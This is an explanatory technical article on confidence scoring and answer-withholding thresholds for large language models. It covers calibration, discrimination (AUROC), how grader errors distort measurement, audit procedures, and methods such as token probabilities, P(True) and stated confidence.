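# Confidence scores for free-form model answers and thresholds for declining to answer

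## What a confidence score and an answering threshold do

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give false answers, which often read as fluently as true ones. Developers can give each answer a confidence score, which estimates how likely the answer is to be correct, and withhold answers with low scores. Researchers call the general technique selective prediction. Its theory goes back to papers by Chow in 1957 and 1970.

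Suppose someone asks where the video game Fallout 76 takes place, and the model writes "Appalachia". A confidence score of 0.9 means that the system estimates a 90% probability that this answer is correct. A different answer, such as "Nevada", would need its own score. In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) distinguish confidence from uncertainty, which measures how much a model's possible answers to a question vary and so depends only on the question. In their experiments, confidence predicted better than uncertainty whether a particular answer was right. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the distinction and notes that reversing the order of uncertainty scores turns them into confidence scores. The converted score is still the same for every answer to a given question.

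### Why free-form answers are harder to score

On a multiple-choice question, anyone with access to the model's output probabilities can read off the probability of each option and rescale them to sum to one. Confidence is harder to measure for a free-form answer, which the model writes in its own words. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) point out in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* that generation produces a probability for each token given the tokens before it, and none of these is the probability that the whole answer is correct.

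One difficulty is that a model can word the same answer in several ways. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a model asked which city Zeus was the patron god of might write "Olympia", "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece" or "Corinth". The first two strings give the same answer, so the probability of the exact string "Olympia" understates the model's total probability for Olympia. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, address this by defining confidence over classes of equivalent wordings.

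Free-form questions also have no fixed list of possible answers. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) gives this unbounded answer space as one reason why tools built for multiple choice fail on free-form answers. A question may also have many correct answers, as "Name an animal that lives in the desert" does. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) show in *Why Don't You Know?* that if a model spreads its probability evenly over N correct answers, each receives 1/N. With twenty correct answers, each scores only 0.05, although any of them would do. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) reports this effect in experiments, where accuracy rose with the number of correct answers while confidence fell.

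Some replies are only partly right, such as "Greece" when the correct answer is "Olympia". A grader, which can be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether to label each answer correct or incorrect. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), for instance, uses a grading model instructed to accept "Albert Einstein" when the reference answer is "Einstein", and to reject "Pacific Ocean" when it is "Atlantic Ocean".

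### The threshold, on ten answers

Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, write the score of answer *a* to question *q* as *s*(*q*, *a*) and the threshold as τ. The system gives its highest-scoring answer if *s*(*q*, *a*) > τ. Otherwise it abstains, meaning it declines to answer because confidence is too low. The user may then see "I don't know", or the question may go to a human reviewer.

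The table shows ten invented answers to ten questions, sorted by score, with the system's action at two thresholds.

| Answer | Score | Grade | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | correct | give | give |
| 2 | 0.92 | correct | give | give |
| 3 | 0.88 | correct | give | give |
| 4 | 0.81 | incorrect | give | give |
| 5 | 0.74 | correct | give | give |
| 6 | 0.66 | correct | give | abstain |
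| 7 | 0.58 | incorrect | give | abstain |
| 8 | 0.45 | correct | abstain | abstain |
| 9 | 0.32 | incorrect | abstain | abstain |
| 10 | 0.20 | incorrect | abstain | abstain |

Coverage is the share of all questions that the system answers. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Without a threshold, coverage is 100% and selective risk is 40%. At a threshold of 0.5, the system gives seven answers, two of them wrong, so coverage is 70% and selective risk is 2/7, or about 29%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes one wrong answer (answer 7) and one correct answer (answer 6), which lowers coverage to 50% and selective risk to 1/5, or 20%.

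Coverage falls or stays the same as the threshold rises. Selective risk usually falls too, but not always. A threshold of 0.6 would have kept answer 6 and dropped answer 7, for a coverage of 60% and a risk of 17%, both better than at 0.7. Any threshold high enough to exclude answer 4, which was wrong with a score of 0.81, also excludes answer 5 and leaves at most three answers. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve.

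Both quantities are necessary. A system that always abstains makes no errors, but its selective risk is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a less extreme example, in which one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. As a share of all questions, the first model gives far fewer wrong answers (0.05% against 8%) but also far fewer correct ones (4.95% against 72%). Neither count shows which model is better at choosing what to answer, since the second might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers. A fair comparison holds coverage fixed. Withholding five of the ten answers above at random would on average halve the number of errors, but the expected selective risk would stay at 40%, because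 a random choice uses no information about which answers are correct.

### Calibration and discrimination

A good confidence score is calibrated and discriminates well, but a score can have either property without the other. A score is calibrated if it matches how often answers are correct, so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, whatever its numerical values. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting one half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table contains six correct and four incorrect answers, which make 24 such pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 20 of them, so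 the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83.

If all ten scores are replaced with 0.6, they are perfectly calibrated, because six of the ten answers are correct. But they can't separate correct answers from incorrect ones, so any threshold below 0.6 returns all ten answers and any other threshold returns none. Matta and colleagues make this argument with a constant score equal to the model's average accuracy, and Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use the same figure of 0.6. Scores can also rank answers perfectly while being badly calibrated. If every correct answer is scored 0.2 and every incorrect one 0.1, a threshold of 0.15 returns all six correct answers and no incorrect ones. But answers scored 0.2 are right every time, and an operator who read the scores as probabilities and set the threshold at 0.5 would get no answers.

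Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. One can use a calibration set, made up of graded answers held back for the purpose, to fit a rescaling that changes the scores but keeps their order, and so cannot improve the ranking. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, did this for the model Qwen3-14B on trivia questions. The mean squared difference between score and outcome fell from 0.314 to 0.189, while the AUROC, which measures ranking, stayed at 0.779.

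In an experiment by Alves and Vermeersch, the confidence score that was initially better calibrated was worse for deciding which questions to answer. When they prompted a small model, gemma-2-2b-it, to state its own confidence, the average gap between score and accuracy was only 0.07. But the AUROC was 0.57, the 10,705 answers shared eight distinct scores, and no threshold produced a set of answers that was 90% correct. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state had a gap of 0.22 but an AUROC of 0.88. With a threshold on the classifier's score, the model could answer 62.1% of the questions at 95% accuracy, and rescaling cut the gap to 0.006. The experiment covers one model of two billion parameters, and about 98% of its answers come from a dataset in which a supplied passage contains the answer, so the size of the difference between the two scores may not carry over to other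 systems.

Calibration still matters once the ranking is good, because it links the threshold to an expected accuracy. If the score is calibrated, answers above 0.8 will be correct at least 80% of the time on average, but only for questions like those in the calibration set. Matta and colleagues stress that calibration depends on the set of questions as well as the score, and that a score calibrated on a whole set can be far off on part of it. If the four wrong answers in the table all concerned medieval history, a constant score of 0.6 would be right overall but badly wrong for questions on that subject.

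Even when a confidence score is well calibrated, a threshold can discard many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated score with an AUROC of 0.71, at the low end of the 0.70 to 0.85 range they found in published work on factual questions. Cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers.

### Unclear questions and refusals

The Fallout question names the game, but a user might instead ask where "the new fallout game" takes place, an example from Cole and colleagues. The uncertainty may then be about the fact, which game the user means, or both. They write the probability of an answer *a* to a question *q* as a sum over the question's possible readings *d*: P(*a* | *q*) = Σ P(*a* | *d*) P(*d* | *q*). Suppose the model gives "Appalachia" a probability of 0.95 for Fallout 76, but there is an even chance that the user means another game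 with a different setting. The probability that the answer suits the user is then about 0.48, whereas a score computed for the Fallout 76 reading alone would be 0.95.

Annotators found that more than half of the questions in NQ-Open, a standard collection of real search queries, were ambiguous. Ambiguous questions are also hard to spot. The best method that Cole and colleagues tried labelled questions as ambiguous or clear with 58% accuracy, on a set where labelling every question ambiguous would have scored 53%. Even a carefully worded question can have two possible answers. For example, as of 2023 the Philadelphia Eagles had last won the Super Bowl in the 2017 season, but the game was played in February 2018, so Lin and colleagues count both years as possible answers to the question of when the team last won.

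Goloburda and colleagues tested how ambiguity affects confidence scores. They wrote 539 questions in three versions: one with a single correct answer, one that accepted any of several answers, and one with a key detail removed. Then they ran sixteen scoring methods on five models and measured how well each score picked out the answers to reject, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. On the single-answer questions, the best method reached 0.644. When they mixed in the questions with missing details, all sixteen methods did worse, and the best reached 0.453. The models almost never asked for clarification. They consistently answered one reading of the question, so the methods gave those answers high confidence scores. None of the five was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, so the result may not hold for newer systems.

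A low score can occur when the model lacks the fact, when several answers are valid, or when the question is ambiguous. The system should abstain or look up the fact in the first case, give one of the valid answers in the second, and ask what the user means in the third. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes to estimate ambiguity from the possible readings of the question, without generating answers. Some questions have no answer that any person or model could know, and the system should abstain on these even if its answer looks confident.

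Refusing a harmful request is different from declining to answer because confidence is low. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) use "abstention" in *Know Your Limits* for every refusal to answer and list three grounds for it: the question is not answerable, the model's confidence is too low, or the question or the response conflicts with human values. Anyone setting a threshold would do better to reserve the word for low confidence. A model may have an accurate answer to a request for help with a weapon, but a high confidence score is no reason to give it. If an evaluation counts safety refusals as abstentions, coverage will depend partly on a content policy that changing the threshold cannot affect.

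### The order of work

Grading comes first because mistakes in the labels affect every later step. Scoring comes next, followed by calibration on graded answers that were not used to build the score. The threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is, which can be expressed as a target accuracy or as an error penalty, the points lost for a wrong answer when a correct one earns 1 and an abstention 0. The last step is to measure coverage and selective risk on fresh questions, which can give unexpected results. Terven and colleagues calibrated their model's score on 500 questions and tested it on 2,000 others. At a threshold of 0.65, the system answered 40.2% of them, and 23% of those answers were wrong. At 0.85, it answered two questions, both correctly.

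## Deciding which answers count as correct

To check whether answers scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time, someone has to label each answer correct or incorrect. People can do this by hand for a few hundred answers, but many evaluations contain thousands, so developers usually automate the grading. Most automatic graders compare the model's answer with a reference answer written in advance, and either the comparison or the reference can be wrong.

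### Ways to grade an answer

Exact match, the simplest method, accepts an answer only if it equals the reference or a listed alias, such as "NYC" for "New York City", ignoring capitalization and punctuation. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time. It seldom accepts a wrong answer but often rejects a correct one whose wording isn't on the list. A partial audit by Terven and colleagues found that 40 answers exact match had rejected were correct, as were all 64 it had accepted.

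Overlap measures are more lenient. The most common, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts. Precision is the length of that series divided by the length of the answer, recall is its length divided by that of the reference, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The grader accepts answers above a cut-off, often 0.3 or 0.5. If the reference is "Olympia" and the model writes "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece", only one of the eight words matches, so precision is 1/8, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.22. A cut-off of 0.3 rejects this correct answer but accepts "Pacific Ocean" when the reference is "Atlantic Ocean", because half the words match and F1 is 0.5. Using recall alone removes the penalty for length, but then a model can pass by listing several candidate answers.

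*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares ROUGE-L with human labels on 200 answers. Humans judged only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L rejected to be wrong, compared with 74% of those that a grading model rejected. The sample deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE-L and the grading model disagreed, so ROUGE-L probably does better on ordinary answers. Embedding measures such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of words and can match synonyms, but in the same paper BERTScore agreed with the grading model's labels less closely than ROUGE-L did.

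Entailment-style graders use a smaller model trained to check whether one text supports another. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, had four people label each of 450 answers. AlignScore, an entailment-style grader, and a large language model prompted to act as a grader agreed best with the human labels. Results for the overlap and embedding measures depended heavily on the cut-off for counting an answer as correct, and the best cut-off varied between question sets.

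A large language model used as a grader reads the question, the reference and the answer, and can recognise a paraphrase, but its errors are harder to predict. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists sensitivity to the wording of the prompt, the position of the text and the grading model's knowledge. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, add that the label can change when the same model grades the same answer twice. They also found that grading models did poorly on writing tasks with many valid answers, where a good answer may look nothing like the reference. When the answer is code, running tests on it avoids this problem.

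Human reviewers make mistakes too. Researchers usually report agreement between reviewers as Cohen's kappa, (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The annotators in *The Illusion of Progress* reached 0.80. The labels also depend on the instructions reviewers receive. Santilli and colleagues told their annotators to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge, so those labels measure agreement with the reference, even if the reference is wrong.

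### Correct, incorrect and not attempted

Many evaluations use the three grades of SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. A correct answer contains the whole reference answer and doesn't contradict it. An incorrect answer contradicts the reference, even if only tentatively. A reply that neither gives the full reference nor contradicts it counts as not attempted. For example, if the question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect, and "I don't know" is not attempted.

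The third grade, abstention, can change how two models compare. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%, while o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. Their accuracy was similar, but selective risk was 54% (26/48) for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 76% (75/99) for o4-mini. When fitting a confidence score, a developer should leave replies such as "I don't know" out of the calibration set and count them as lost coverage. If they are counted as errors, as in *The Illusion of Progress*, a score can look good just by detecting refusals.

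Wei and colleagues read 300 of their grading model's decisions and disagreed with two. They also had a new person answer 1,000 of the questions, and the grading model marked 56 of those answers wrong. When they checked the 56, they found that 15 were correct, 13 were the person's mistakes, and 28 exposed faults in the questions or references, which suggests an error rate of about 3% in SimpleQA. The 15 correct answers were only 1.5% of all the person's answers, but more than a quarter of those marked wrong.

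In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reduced the set to 1,000 questions. They removed near-duplicates (119 of the originals were about when various Colombian municipalities were founded) and 145 questions that were ambiguous or had conflicting sources. They also corrected some references and gave numerical ones an acceptable range. The original grader had rejected 8,333 as the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 because the reference was 8,282, but the new grader accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. On an unchanged set of 1,073 questions, the ranges alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4. Haas and colleagues made the final set hard by favouring questions that three leading models had got wrong, so a confidence score calibrated on it may be too low for everyday questions.

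### Hedged, partial and outdated answers

A grader should judge a hedged reply by the answer it settles on. Asked for the names of Barack Obama's children, a model that replies "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" is correct, and one that suggests "James" is incorrect however tentative it sounds. SimpleQA's original instructions marked a reply incorrect if it listed several candidates without choosing one, while Haas and colleagues mark it not attempted. The hedge should not affect the label. If it does, a confidence score that only detects cautious wording will seem to detect errors.

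Partial answers need a grading rule fixed in advance. SimpleQA accepts "San Francisco" for "San Francisco, California" when the question asks only for the city, but marks "Malia" alone as incorrect when the question asks for both children. Vague replies are harder to classify. When the correct answer is 120,000 citations, SimpleQA counts "more than 50k" as not attempted. An operator whose system would show that reply to users as an answer should count it as incorrect, because treating it as an abstention lowers the measured selective risk without making the system more useful.

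Benchmarks mostly avoid outdated answers by choosing questions whose answers don't change. For example, a SimpleQA question about Meredith's partner in Grey's Anatomy specifies season 13 because the answer may differ in later seasons. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) also allows questions that state a date, such as who was US president in 1995. Real users often leave the date out, so an operator should record when each reference answer was last checked and mark an answer incorrect if it used to be true but no longer is. If the reference is out of date, the grader will mark a current answer incorrect.

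### How grader errors distort calibration

Suppose a confidence score is perfectly calibrated, and 900 of the 1,000 answers with a score of 0.9 are correct. If the grader rejects one correct answer in ten and makes no other mistakes, it marks 810 correct. Measured accuracy is then 81%, and the score looks overconfident by nine points. A developer who recalibrates the score to match will change 0.9 to 0.81, and a system with a threshold of 0.85 will then withhold all 1,000 answers, although 90% of them are correct.

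If true accuracy is *a*, and the grader rejects a share *f* of correct answers and accepts a share *g* of incorrect ones, then measured accuracy is *m* = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*g*.

| True accuracy | Measured, if the grader rejects 10% of correct answers | Measured, if it also accepts 10% of incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 82% |
| 70% | 63% | 66% |
| 50% | 45% | 50% |
| 30% | 27% | 34% |

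With errors in both directions, a well-calibrated score looks overconfident at the top of the range and underconfident at the bottom.

If *f* and *g* are known, the true accuracy is *a* = (*m* − *g*)/(1 − *f* − *g*). The denominator shrinks as the grader gets closer to guessing, which magnifies any error in the estimates of *f* and *g*. The error rates can also vary from one set of answers to another. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) lists differences in question difficulty and answer style as unsolved problems for such corrections. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that applying the same correction to two models can rank the worse one higher, so the developer should estimate *f* and *g* separately for each model.

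Grader errors also affect discrimination. Ielanskyi and colleagues show that if a grader flips each label at random with probability *p*, the measured AUROC is AUROC × (1 − 2*p*) + *p*. With *p* = 0.1, an AUROC of 0.83 becomes 0.76. This holds for a set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. If 90% of the answers are correct, a more general formula from Santilli and colleagues gives 0.66, because half of the answers marked incorrect are actually correct.

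### How the grader changes the ranking of confidence scores

Random grading errors pull every confidence method's AUROC towards 0.5 but on average leave the methods in the same order. The order can change when the grading errors are correlated with the confidence score. Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence methods on four question sets and four models of about seven billion parameters, grading the same answers with seven correctness measures. The ranking of the methods changed with the choice of measure.

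They traced much of the effect to answer length. One simple confidence score multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Each factor is below 1, so longer answers tend to score lower. ROUGE F1 also falls as an answer gets longer, as in the Olympia example. A long correct answer can therefore get both a low score and an "incorrect" label, which makes the score look better at detecting errors than it is. When Santilli and colleagues used answer length alone as the score, it did well against labels from overlap and embedding measures but came last against labels from grading models.

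In *The Illusion of Progress*, the choice of correctness labels changed both the AUROCs and the ranking of six methods on real search queries answered by Mistral 7B. Perplexity, a score based on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels but 0.584 with labels from a grading model, and dropped from third place to fifth. Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, fell from 0.836 to 0.729 but moved from fourth place to first. With Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions, perplexity's AUROC hardly changed (0.709 against 0.700), so the size of the distortion depends on the model. In another test, repeating the sentences of Mistral's answers four times raised a measured AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964, though the repetition added no facts.

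Answer length can also be a real sign of error. When examples in the prompt showed the models how to answer, the average length of repeated answers predicted the grading model's labels with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.72, close to semantic entropy's 0.73 to 0.77. Length did better here than in Santilli and colleagues' results, and a new confidence score should at least beat it.

The choice of grader can also make a favoured method look better. When Ielanskyi and colleagues picked the most favourable grader for each of fourteen methods in turn, perplexity's share of top-three places rose from 12.5% to 44.4%. Even when only models did the grading, a method's AUROC varied with the choice of model and prompt, with a standard deviation of up to 0.04, as large as many of the differences between methods. They recommend averaging the AUROCs obtained with several grading models and prompts. Using four graders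 roughly halved the variation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further.

### When the labels are wrong in the same way

Averaging doesn't help if all the graders share a mistake. Suppose a reference answer repeats the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Graders who rely on it will mark a model correct for repeating the myth and incorrect for denying it. A score fitted to many such labels estimates the probability that the grader will accept an answer, not the probability that the answer is true. Testing on more labels from the same source won't reveal the problem, because the score will look well calibrated there too. Terven and colleagues cite the TruthfulQA benchmark as evidence that language models reproduce common misconceptions.

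When one model both grades the answers and produces the confidence score, it may give a wrong answer a high score and then mark it correct. Santilli and colleagues warn that this could inflate the score's measured performance. A grader from a different model family reduces the risk, but only checking against outside sources can catch errors that both models share. Faulty reference answers also limit how strict a risk target anyone can verify. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, so measured selective risks of 2% and 4% may reflect the same true risk.

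### Auditing a grader

An audit compares the grader's labels with careful human ones. For *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of code errors, the researchers labelled 138 responses without seeing the grading model's output, then re-examined every disagreement. Agreement was 94%, with a kappa of 0.91. Re-examining only the disagreements can make a grader look better than it is, because people may change their labels to match it and nobody revisits the cases where both made the same mistake. For *FACTUM* (2026), a study of false citations, two assessors independently labelled 100 of the grading model's judgments. The grading model agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.68 compared with 0.71.

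A sound audit combines blind labelling with two independent reviewers:

1. Write down the rules for hedged, partial and outdated answers before anyone labels.
2. Grade all the answers automatically, then draw 200 at random from those marked correct and 200 from those marked incorrect. Check a smaller sample of those marked not attempted.
3. Have two people label each answer separately, checking sources as well as the reference. Hide the automatic grade, the confidence score, the model's name and the other person's label.
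4. Let a third person settle disagreements between the two, also without seeing the automatic grade. Report the kappa from before this step.
5. Estimate the grader's error rates, weighting each sample by the size of the group it came from.

Suppose a grader marks 1,620 of 2,000 answers correct and 380 incorrect, and reviewers check 200 from each group. They find no errors among the 200 marked correct, but judge that 95 of the 200 marked incorrect are correct. That suggests the grader wrongly rejected about 180 answers (380 × 95/200), so true accuracy is about 90% rather than 81%, and the grader rejects about one correct answer in ten. Sampling error in the rejected group makes the accuracy estimate uncertain by about 1.3 percentage points either way. Up to about 1.5% of all the accepted answers could also be wrong, even though the reviewers found no errors in their sample.

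The auditor should then compare the error rates for long and short answers and for high and low confidence scores. If the grader wrongly rejects 20% of long correct answers but only 2% of short ones, a single correction for the whole set will leave the length bias in place, so the developer should fix the grader before comparing scores. To find the causes, Haas and colleagues graded each answer ten times with increased randomness, then read the answers whose grades varied most. This takes little work, but it won't find errors that the grader makes every time, so it can't replace the blind sample. A new answering model, grading prompt or mix of questions requires a new audit, since each can change the error rates.

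## Scores from token probabilities and from asking the model

A developer can get a confidence score from an existing model without training anything. The score can be calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in its answer. The developer can also show the model its answer and use the probability that it replies "True", or ask it to state its confidence as a percentage.

### The probability of the answer's tokens

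Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens, which are words or parts of words, gives the probability of the whole string. Programs add logarithms instead, because the products quickly become tiny. For an answer *a* of *T* tokens to a question *q*, the sequence log-probability is

log P(*a* | *q*) = Σₜ log *p*(*a*ₜ | *q*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁), summed from *t* = 1 to *T*.

The length-normalised form divides this sum by *T* to reduce the penalty on long answers. The exponential of the result is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and perplexity is the reciprocal of that mean.

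Suppose a model answers the question about Zeus's city with the invented probabilities below. For simplicity, each word counts as one token, as does the marker that ends the answer.

| Answer | Tokens | Log-probability | Probability | Length-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia | 2 | −0.80 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Zeus was the patron god of Olympia | 8 | −0.92 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Zeus was the patron god of Corinth | 8 | −2.30 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

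The two correct wordings have a total probability of 0.85, but neither reaches 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 on the string's probability would withhold both. The split also causes ranking errors that rescaling the scores can't fix. A year has few possible wordings, so "1969", with a probability of 0.60 on another question, would rank above "Olympia" at 0.45, even though the two wordings of the Olympia answer total 0.85.

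Length-normalising causes a different error. The wrong sentence about Corinth scores 0.75, above the correct one-word answer at 0.67. The five words after "Zeus" are almost certain, so they raise the average. Only the city's name answers the question, and there the model gives Olympia a probability of 0.8 and Corinth 0.2. Asking for short answers and scoring only the tokens that name the answer reduces both problems.

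In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) measured how much less accurate token-probability scores can be when a question has several correct answers. On arithmetic questions such as "Name any prime number below 208", GPT-3's length-normalised score had a mean squared error of 0.374. Giving every answer a fixed score did better, at 0.341. On multiplication and division questions with a single correct answer, the token score did better, at 0.104 against 0.153 for the fixed score. They note that adding up the probabilities of all paraphrases is sometimes feasible, but that a complex claim has too many to list.

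A false sentence can also consist of predictable words. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows".

### P(True): asking whether the answer is correct

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced a score that replaces the probability of a whole string with that of a single token. They first had the model answer the question. Then they gave it a new prompt containing the question, the proposed answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". The prompt ended with "The proposed answer is:", so the next token should pick an option. With *p*(A) and *p*(B) as the probabilities of the two options, the normalised score is

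P(True) = *p*(A) / (*p*(A) + *p*(B)).

If the model gives option A a probability of 0.54 and option B 0.06, P(True) is 0.54/0.60, or 0.90. The remaining 0.40 belongs to other tokens, such as the start of an explanation. A developer should log this remainder, because if the two options together get only a few percent of the probability, the model isn't following the format and the ratio means little.

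Wording affects P(True) much less. "Olympia" and "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia" can both score near 0.9, because the model rates whether the claim is true and its probability isn't divided between phrasings. Likewise, when a question has many correct answers, each can get a high P(True).

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built on this in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*. They scored free-form text by having the model predict a single token, reasoning that models are better calibrated on single tokens than on long strings. One of their methods asks the model whether a single answer is true. Another lists several sampled answers under letters and scores each by the probability of its letter. The listed answers share the total probability, so two wordings of the same answer split it again. If all the listed answers are wrong, one of them still gets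 the highest score, so Ren and colleagues tried adding "None of the above". Kadavath and colleagues had found that even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose that option too rarely on multiple-choice questions.

*The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence that single-token probabilities track correctness. Models answered simple two-choice questions about images. When Qwen 2.5 7B compared the contrast of two patches, the gap between its raw scores for the two options predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.907. These were perceptual tasks with the options given, so the result is not direct evidence about free-form factual answers.

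#### Designing the prompt

P(True) depends heavily on examples in the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues found that without them, scores for typical answers were close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With twenty graded examples, scores were reasonably calibrated on trivia, arithmetic, word prediction and code. The examples improved calibration more than AUROC. They should include both correct and incorrect answers, and none should come from the set used to test the score.

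Showing the model other attempts at the same question also helped. Kadavath and colleagues sampled five answers, listed them as brainstormed ideas, and asked the model whether one of them was correct. If the list for the third US president contains "Thomas Jefferson" twice and "James Monroe" once, the model can compare Monroe with Jefferson. This improved results on all the short-answer tasks but helped less with code and worked solutions to maths problems, and it requires generating the extra answers.

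Models can also favour one option regardless of the evidence. In a task to judge whether one circle was above or below another, Kumaran and colleagues estimated that Qwen 2.5 7B would choose "below" only about 12.5% of the time when the evidence was evenly balanced. A developer can check for this bias in P(True) by swapping the order of "True" and "False", and average the two scores if they differ.

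A model's preference for its own answers is harder to correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size were better at sorting correct from incorrect answers when a smaller model had written them. A model tends to write answers it already rates as probable, so it also tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible when it evaluates them. P(True) was still useful, since accuracy among answers scored above 0.5 was well above the overall rate, and the difference grew with model size.

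### Stated confidence

The third score is a number or phrase that the model writes as text. Lin, Hilton and Evans were the first to get calibrated confidence about a model's own answers this way. They had to train GPT-3 to do it, using its accuracy on each type of arithmetic question as the target.

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) showed that newer chat models could state their confidence from a prompt alone. They tested five models on trivia, science exam questions and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Because many commercial models did not reveal token probabilities, their baseline took ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common one. On trivia, GPT-4's stated percentages had a calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.024, compared with 0.078 for the baseline.

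However, the baseline was slightly better at choosing which trivia questions to answer. Tian and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, where higher is better. GPT-4 scored 0.950 with the baseline and 0.937 with stated percentages. On the science questions, stated percentages did better, with 0.843 against 0.820 for the baseline.

Asking a model for several candidate answers, each with a probability, often gives less inflated confidence scores. When GPT-4 listed four guesses for each science question and Tian and colleagues kept the most probable, its calibration error fell from 0.201 to 0.056, while the area under the curve fell from 0.843 to 0.815. They also let models choose phrases such as "Almost certain" and "Likely", and converted these to numbers in two ways. One used the average interpretation of 123 people in a survey. The other used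 the model's accuracy on graded questions when it chose each phrase, and this cut the calibration error of gpt-3.5-turbo on science questions from 0.166 to 0.064. The second method is the better way to convert phrases, because a model's "likely" may not match a reader's.

Xiong and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion on a wider range of tasks, including maths, law and commonsense questions. GPT-4's stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.627 across eight question sets, ranging from 0.52 for counting objects to 0.81 for school maths problems. GPT-3's average was 0.513, barely above chance. They also had the model rate its answer in a separate session, as in P(True), but reply with a percentage. Of the prompts tested, this gave GPT-4 the most consistent improvement, while asking for several guesses worked best for GPT-3.5.

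### Stated confidence in current models

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) shows that some newer models, but not all, do much better. It gave fifteen models 200 unpublished questions three times and asked for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact words of well-known books, and facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score (the mean squared difference between score and outcome) at 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367.

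Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. Its Brier score was better than the roughly 0.143 it would have received for stating 82.7% every time, so its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. This is less serious than it sounds, because a model that got 60% right and always stated 60% would be perfectly calibrated and still score 0.24.

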